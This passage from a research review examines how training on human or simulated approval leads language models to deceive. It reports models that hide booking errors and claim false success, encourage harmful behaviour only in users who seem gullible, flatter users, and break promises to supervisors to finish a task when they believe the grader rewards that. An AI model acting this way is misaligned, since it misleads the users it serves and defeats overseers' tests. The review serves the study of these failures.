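The first was that the model being trained received only the opening of each story, cut to about 480 tokens. When they had GPT-4o check these openings, it rated about 87% of them insufficient to settle the question. The second was that the reward model never received the story. It was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and can only become more persuasive. An appendix table in the original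 paper does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs. But the table also leaves it out of the inputs for the model being trained, which did receive the opening, so readers could hardly have spotted the problem.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. With the original settings, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, which required a newer Llama model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with roughly 50% in the original.

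In a further run that cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline. The original pattern thus depended on details of the setup.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said that they had meant the reward models to be flawed. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that earlier experiments had also hidden the story from judges. They added that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power may still do it. They still called the effect unintended because they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive people, but they accepted that people could disagree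 about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues point out, however, that the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the story.

The critics reran only part of the original study. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would fool people more often. They didn't rerun the specialised reward model, though it has the same flaw. For programming, they found that the original study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might encourage dense code. But they didn't retrain that model, and they doubt that these limits explain most of the effect.

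Higher accuracy would reduce the share of answers that are both wrong and approved, even if wrong answers stayed just as convincing. If half of all answers are wrong and evaluators approve 70% of those, that share is 35%. If only 30% are wrong, it is 21%, slightly below the 23% that the original rates imply before training.

The reading experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when the evaluator has no access to the source, an extreme version of the situation that Lang's team describes. But a competent developer would normally give the reward model the source, so the experiment is poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more persuasive because its reward resembled how people check code, but it comes from one small model and ten evaluators. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead,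 but they dispute how strong the effect is in practice.

### False claims by a model that has the facts

Missing information can't explain a model's false answer if the model was given the correct one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such answers in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shopping assistant. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. In the simulation, a user wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant also has information about the cheapest product, which shows that the product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the question open.

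The researchers compared a Llama 3 model with a version that they had trained, in an earlier study, to satisfy users immediately. When the assistant's information showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before that training and 67.9% after. When the information left the question open, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The assistant also became more accurate about products that did have the feature, from 87.5% to 97.8%, because it said yes more often in all three situations.

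To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and what the model tells the user. The index is close to 1 if the statements are unrelated to the beliefs and close to 0 if they track them, but it is also close to 0 for a consistent liar, who reliably says the opposite of what they believe. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between belief and statement and had not damaged the beliefs. That conclusion assumes that multiple-choice probabilities are a fair measure of what a model believes.

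The paper also reports more palters and other evasive language after training, but these are much harder to judge than whether a product has 5G. The evidence for this increase is weaker, because an AI model did the labelling and people who labelled the same kind of text barely agreed with one another.

The size of the increase reflects how the researchers built the test. They used the cheapest product because it would please the user most if it had the feature, so an honest answer would reduce the user's satisfaction as much as possible. Most questions that people ask a chatbot don't involve such a strong conflict between truth and satisfaction. A company could easily catch these errors by checking its assistant's claims against the product data, but a shopper who sees only the price can't catch them, at least until the product arrives.

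## Chatbots shaped by users' approval, product tests and competition

Companies also train chatbots on users' approval, such as presses of the thumbs-up button. Unlike paid raters, users give this feedback for free, and they are the customers the company hopes to keep.

Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his brother over an unpaid loan and asks a chatbot whether he did the right thing. A paid rater reading the exchange would know neither brother, but the man is judging an assessment of his own behavior, which could be unfavorable. He may press thumbs-up within a minute, months before he finds out how the advice affected his family. Companies also track how many users come back, so his return visits count as approval too. If the answer pleases him, he may return the next day with another question and rate that answer as well. Users who leave in disgust stop giving ratings, so over time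 more of the feedback comes from people who like the chatbot as it is.

A chatbot also has information about its user, from the conversation so far and sometimes from a memory of earlier ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only habits that please raters on average.

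*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on agreeable chatbots, cites a survey of 1,019 South Koreans who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum had found the poster in the wrong and GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Some participants read a reply that backed them, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people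 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to affirm them or to disapprove.

People who received affirmation felt more in the right than those who received disapproval, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and 1.0 in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

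Yet they rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source's competence and integrity 6–9% more in the first and third experiments, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. A reward model trained on these ratings would tend to score affirming replies higher. A company that counted return visits would also fav​or such replies, if people acted on their intentions.

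In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied style separately from content and found that a warm tone wasn't responsible: a friendly, human-sounding reply shifted people's judgment of the quarrel no more than a neutral one that took the same side. In the second, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies influenced them just as much.

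The imagined quarrels are better evidence that people were misled, because the forum's verdict is a rough guide to who was right. Nobody established who was right in the live conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. The experiments also compared affirmation with outright disapproval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from each. The researchers had considered using neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement.

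Deployed chatbots already tend to affirm their users. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, the paper reports that the models endorsed users' actions 48% more than people did. The chart shows this as a difference from a human rate of 39%, so it probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. But the models' rate excludes replies that took no clear side, and the median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 requests.

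Lee describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

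Participants may have felt that they learned something without learning it, and Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Each participant also had only one conversation. Someone who relies on a chatbot for months might come to value its occasional objections.

Cheng's participants trusted the affirming chatbot more, and many described it as objective, fair or honest. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three further experiments in which people tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. But according to University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, open flattery made people sceptical, while a quieter shift towards their views seemed more authentic. If this pattern holds, selection by users would remove the most obvious flattery and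 leave the kind that is harder to notice.

The experiments that PsyPost describes also found that agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one side of the facts, whereas people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation. A chatbot could therefore be kind to the man who fell out with his brother and still mention that the brother had lost his job. Training on approval wouldn't necessarily produce that combination, because the warm responses it selects from may also tend to be one-sided.

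### Training on simulated users

Cheng and colleagues measured what users reward but did not train a model on it. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, played by other language models, which rated its replies high or low. The researchers trained it to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

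| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Help with a booking | News that the booking had worked | To hide errors or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Earlier advice that led them to try it, because they then enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
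| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | To agree with even the most extreme opinions |

The model behaved well at first in most cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse as training continued. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The booking setting resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the agent that hides error messages. The model tries to book a flight and gets an error, but the user can't see the attempt. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it hadn't tried yet, by asking for more details, and to question the trip itself ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). A real traveller would eventually discover that the confirmation was false, but only after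 rating the conversation.

Most real users would probably not thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a few exploitable users. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. With just 2% of users exploitable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

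The covariance formula shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement scores one point above sound advice with exploitable users and one point below it with everyone else. If the model couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would score 0.96 points lower on average, and training would remove it. If it can tell them apart, selection works separately on the responses to each group. If 10% of responses to each group are harmful at the start and β = 5, training raises the harmful share to 94% for exploitable users and lowers it to less than 0.1% for everyone else. Across all users, the harmful share falls from 10% to about 2%, so a company that looked only at the average would think training had made the chatbot much safer.

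Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity had a similar weakness. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, even when every user in training had been exploitable. When only 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores. The benchmarks' prompts don't resemble a conversation with an exploitable user, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

One of the two safety measures Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

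The other was a filter, a second language model that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data, whatever the user had thought of them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that rated harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

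That follows from the same arithmetic as the headline examples. The filter set the weight of one kind of misleading reply to zero but left users' preferences unchanged, so the most popular of the remaining replies became the most common. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline conversations that got through.

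Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. When the model encouraged something harmful, it almost always wrote that this was for the user's own good, although it was often willing to manipulate people for that supposed benefit. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can't be used to settle whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

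No real person rated anything in these experiments. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't show how often a commercial chatbot would learn such behaviour. But they are strong evidence that if some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those users, training on approval will teach it to treat them differently.

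### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), give detailed accounts of what happened.

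OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can have that effect. Suppose a flattering response scores half a point below a frank one on the main signal and one point above it on the thumbs signal. The flattering response's combined score is 0.05 points lower when thumbs get 30% of the weight, but 0.10 points higher when they get 40%. If 10% of responses flatter the user before training and β is 10, training reduces that share to 6% with the first weighting and raises it to 23% with the second.

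OpenAI then had to choose among many candidates that engineers had built in slightly different ways. The handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests went into an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between responses shown side by side, and how much people use the chatbot. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

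The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of judgment, just as a second click test would be a poor check on a headline that won the first.

OpenAI also ran what it called a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved. The two accounts of what they found differ. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told them that this team had set up a Slack messaging channel to discuss the sycophancy.

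On either account, managers had favourable numbers, but experienced colleagues had misgivings. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that might have settled the matter, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The managers launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

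Complaints began at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also described more serious behaviour, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

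That version, known as GG, was an update from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Selection had produced flattery along with traits that OpenAI wanted to keep, much as the fox breeders got spotted coats along with tameness.

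The public may have objected to a version that test users had liked because a compliment that pleases someone rating a single reply can grate by the twentieth conversation. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the people in the test. Neither account includes the data needed to decide between these explanations. Users' objections did lead to a correction within days, which counts against the idea that approval can only make a chatbot worse. But they were objecting to flattery they could see, and GG, whose flattery was less blatant, remained the default.

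OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy and deception as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and explain known limitations when it announces updates. The discussion of independent checks covers how well such release checks work in general.

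The thumbs signal is the most likely cause, but the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams concluded that the cause was too much weight on exchanges users had liked, while OpenAI more cautiously calls this an early assessment. Neither account compares HH with an otherwise identical model trained without the signal.

### Competition for customers, voters and readers

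In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to staff that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever before. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley said the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

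Under competition, a company can lose customers if it alone refuses to exaggerate. Suppose two sellers split a market equally, and an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 56% of the time. The first seller to exaggerate gains six points of market share. When the rival does the same, both return to 50%, but every customer reads an exaggerated pitch. Either seller would then lose six points by returning to honest pitches alone.

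In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models trained to win such contests become less truthful. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

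One training method taught the model to write more like the winners. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the outputs of the original and trained models for various harms. The table gives the results for text feedback, with each model's gain next to its change in misleading content.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
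|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

These figures are less dramatic than the ones in the paper's abstract, which pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both are results for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation. Its social media figures all come from the same model, Qwen, and the same training method. They include a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

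Each test used 1,024 items, so Llama produced only three or four more misleading sales pitches, which could easily be chance. The number of Qwen's social media posts that were flagged rose from about 17 to about 49, far too many to be chance. Llama's posts became more popular and were flagged less often, so popularity and made-up content don't always rise together.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's flagged posts rose again with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, while Llama's barely changed. In elections, the average change in disinformation across models and methods was zero. Even before training on either audience, the models' rates differed between the two sets of runs (1.66% and 2.70% for Qwen's posts, 7.78% and 5.86% for Llama's). The fall in Llama's flagged posts with the first audience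 is therefore not much larger than the difference between its two untrained rates.

For speeches and posts, the check for "disinformation" flags any number or quantitative claim that the source doesn't contain. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that wasn't in the source, and it would miss an invented quotation. El and Zou also found that populist language, such as "take back", generally increased, but a populist speech can be accurate.

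They then tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences. Participants compared pitches from Llama before and after text feedback and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The choices came from 38 people in two groups, one of which judged pitches for 25 products and the other for 24 different ones. Because each person made many choices and each product came up many times, the choices are less independent than the paper's significance test assumes. More importantly, at the flagged rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether people prefer misleading pitches. It does provide decent evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive.

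To know that, we would need to measure how often a pitch with an invented claim beat an honest one for the same product. We can't calculate this covariance between misleading and winning from El and Zou's totals before and after training. Training could also have made Qwen more specific in general, so that it used more numbers of every kind, some of them wrong.

Real markets have protections that the simulation lacked. A customer whose phone case turns out not to be silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and US law prohibits deceptive sales practices. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train an OpenAI model on the election task, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

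AI companies also compete on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by visitors' votes between pairs of responses. These voters judge answers to their own questions, as users do, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they favoured responses that agreed even with invalid moral claims. Leaderboards are also subject to the winner's curse. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes against rivals of the same strength. The luckiest version will win about 52.4% of its votes, and publishing only that result will make the model look better than it is. As with headlines, further votes on the published version would correct for luck, but flattery would still attract votes.

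## How to tell whether the evaluator's choices caused the deception

Suppose a company trains a chatbot for renters on their thumbs-up ratings. A user asks how soon a landlord must return a deposit, and the chatbot answers fourteen days, although the law allows thirty. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Evaluator selection: renters liked hearing about a short deadline, and training on their ratings made that answer more common.
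- Plain error: the chatbot learned from an inaccurate web page, and the answer would be just as common if nobody had rated anything.
- Producer's intent: the company also sells legal help and told the chatbot to encourage disputes.
- System's aim: the chatbot has the right figure but gives the wrong one because that serves something it pursues, such as high ratings.

The answer looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator has to compare many answers, or change something and see whether the answers change too. The table lists each explanation's predictions when it is the only one that applies.

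| Test | Evaluator selection | Plain error | Producer's intent | System's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare approval with gold labels before and after selection | Approval of wrong answers rises | Approval of wrong answers stays about the same | Approval of wrong answers may be high from the start | Approval of wrong answers may be high from the start |
| Vary the selection pressure | Misleading share usually rises with pressure | No consistent trend | Misleading share depends on the producer's instructions | Little change if the aim was there before selection |
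| Inspect the candidate pool before selection | Misleading candidates are rarer than among the winners | About as common as among the winners | Already common where they benefit the producer | Already common where they serve the aim |
| Rerun selection with a better-informed evaluator | Misleading share of winners falls from above the pool's level to below it | Falls from about the pool's level to below it | Winners mislead less, but the producer keeps supplying misleading candidates | System misleads less where the evaluator can check, but not elsewhere |
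| Check whether behaviour follows the type of audience | Follows what each audience approved in the past | Same for every audience | Follows the producer's interests | Follows what the system expects to gain from each audience |

### The approval gap

Suppose renters judge 100 of the chatbot's answers from before training and 100 from after it, and a housing lawyer provides the gold labels.

| | Before training | After training |
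|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers approved | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
| All answers approved | 60 | 70 |

Approval has risen by ten points with no gain in accuracy, and all ten extra approvals went to wrong answers. The gap between approval and accuracy has grown from 10 points to 20. Of the answers that renters approve, 43% are now wrong, up from 33%.

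If a is accuracy, t is the approval rate for right answers and f is the false positive rate, then

total approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

Total approval would also have risen from 60% to 70% if accuracy had improved to 75% and both approval rates had stayed the same, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. A company that tracks only total approval can't tell this improvement from the failure in the table.

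Faulty gold labels can make the success look like the failure. Suppose accuracy really rose to 75%, but the lawyer worked from an old edition of the law and marked 25 correct answers as wrong. Renters approve 80% of those 25 answers and 40% of the 25 that really are wrong. They therefore approve 30 of the 50 answers marked wrong, or 60%, so the lawyer's figures would match the table exactly.

Such faults occur in published tests. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examined DeceptionBench, a set of prompts for measuring deception in language models, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the ground truths needed to judge the answers. Its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, but agreement is a weak safeguard here because two people can agree on a label that nothing in the prompt supports.

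When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same judge model and cut-off both times.

The false positive rate can also rise because training fixed the easy mistakes. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers, and renters approve 20% of the 25 obvious ones and 60% of the 25 subtle ones. If training corrects all the obvious ones, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, but the number of wrong answers that renters approve falls from 20 to 15. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

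Even with perfect labels, the comparison shows only that renters approve more wrong answers than they used to. The cause might be that the company trained the chatbot on persuasive legal writing in the same month. To find out whether renters' choices were responsible, someone has to change the selection.

### Changing the selection

Selection pressure is easiest to vary in best-of-N, because only N has to change. If renters' choices favour wrong deadlines, the share of chosen answers that give a wrong deadline should rise as renters choose among two answers, then five, then ten. Picking the winner at random is a useful control, because the share should then stay at the pool's level for any N.

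For training, the equivalent control is a second copy of the model trained on shuffled ratings. It gets the same amount of training but learns nothing about what renters prefer. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Without a control, an experimenter could therefore blame evaluators for misalignment that almost any unusual training would cause.

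Evaluators' choices may still have caused the deception even if the deceptive share stays flat as selection pressure increases. In Eicher's simulation without mutation, stronger pressure hardly changed the final deceptive share. The trend can also reverse if a few honest answers score extremely high. Testing several levels of pressure is therefore safer than comparing two.

Varying the pressure also doesn't reveal what evaluators were responding to. A headline that omits "in a small trial" might win because it promises more or because it is shorter. Soubki and colleagues describe an experiment that dealt with a similar problem in long-tailed widowbirds, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. Females might have preferred long-tailed males for some other quality that went with the tail. The biologist Malte Andersson trimmed the feathers of some males and glued the cut pieces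 onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more success in mating, so the tails themselves attracted females.

An editor could do the same by testing four headlines: a short and a long one that mention the small trial, and a short and a long one that don't. If both short headlines win, readers prefer short headlines, and the false impression is a by-product. If both headlines without the trial win, the omission itself attracts readers. Rewriting a headline usually changes its tone as well, so the editor would need to repeat the test with many stories.

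Inspecting the candidate pool shows which outputs the evaluator could have chosen. For a trained chatbot, the pool is the responses the model would have given before preference tuning. In a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues confirmed that even a trait correlated with reward cannot spread if no response has it.

Small samples can miss rare candidates. If one response in 10,000 gives the wrong deadline, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Strong selection could still make that response common. The pool of candidates may also reflect earlier selection. A newsroom's drafts may be full of exaggeration because its writers copied last year's winners. An investigator who saw only this year's drafts might wrongly blame the writers' intentions.

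The researchers could rerun the selection with better-informed evaluators by showing renters the relevant law before they rate the answers. Suppose 10% of the answers in the pool are misleading, compared with 18% of the winners chosen by ordinary renters and 5% of those chosen by informed renters. The rise from 10% to 18% is evidence that the ordinary renters' choices caused the problem. The fall to 5% doesn't show this by itself, because informed renters would also reject plain errors. If the share stays high in the rerun, the ordinary renters' choices may still be responsible, since people who know the law can still prefer an answer that takes their side.

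Experimenters also have to check what information the system has, since critics faulted Wen and colleagues' reading experiment partly for missing information. A sound design would give the law to only the renters, only the chatbot, both or neither. If wrong answers become more persuasive even when the chatbot has the law, missing information can't be the reason.

The audience test keeps the question the same and changes only the description of the person asking. Williams and colleagues' model would fail this test because it encouraged harmful behaviour only in users who seemed exploitable. Plain error can't explain that pattern, but the pattern could come from a company that targets gullible customers, a model with its own aim, or a habit that past approval shaped in a model with no representation of approval. To tell a habit from an aim, researchers need to give the system new information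 about what an audience wants and see whether its behaviour changes.

### From selection to a system that pursues approval

The evaluator's choices and the system's own aim can both cause a deception, because selection can favour anything that helps win approval. That could be a wrong deadline, a flattering tone or a way of predicting which answer will score well. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions. These patterns can gain or lose influence through selection. If selection strengthens a pattern that predicts what the evaluator will reward and acts on that prediction, the resulting system pursues approval, though nobody designed it to.

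In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presented Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers have mostly debated this question qualitatively. The team verified the framework across different training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

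As a simplification, suppose a strategy's influence after training equals its starting frequency times the number of rounds in which it could earn reward. Suppose also that a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If all 1,000 rounds take place in that environment, the trick remains 100 times as influential. If the rounds are spread evenly over 200 environments, the trick can earn reward in only five rounds, while the general strategy can earn it in all 1,000, so the general strategy ends up twice as influential.

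In this example, a general strategy that started ten times rarer would need ten times as many environments to catch up. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same problem, found a similar relationship, with the boundary between the two outcomes forming a roughly straight line when both scales are logarithmic. A strategy's initial rarity therefore gives limited protection if developers keep adding new kinds of task.

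These models don't show that every widely trained system will seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training can favour equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also make these motivations less advantageous by changing the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that earns reward. A model that simply follows instructions then does about as well as one that studies the grader.

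### Giving models conflicting beliefs about graders and users

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's output. When the grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves the same as one that does what developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed the grader rewarded.

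The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. If they had simply stated the preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or treated it as a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so they gave the model no behaviour to copy.

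In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and this didn't work. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style could infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final design therefore put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style f and users preferred the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

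grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite.

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the users' preference, and about zero if it follows neither. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks.

The researchers applied this method to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general. But only two of the four main evaluations showed a clear rise, and the other two gave mixed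 results.

Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
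| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version was the more dishonest of the two after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. It could therefore do very well on a test that it recognised as a test of honesty. The documents did not create its dishonesty, because 87% was close to its rate before it learned from them. The same pattern appeared in a task that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

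Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but on three of four evaluations the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think they trained this version less effectively and that the original model already favoured the grader. If so, a small gap is hard to interpret, but this doesn't cast doubt on a result as large as 78 points. The method also gave much higher readings for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests than for the unmodified model. On one style feature, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version and 33 for the unmodified one.

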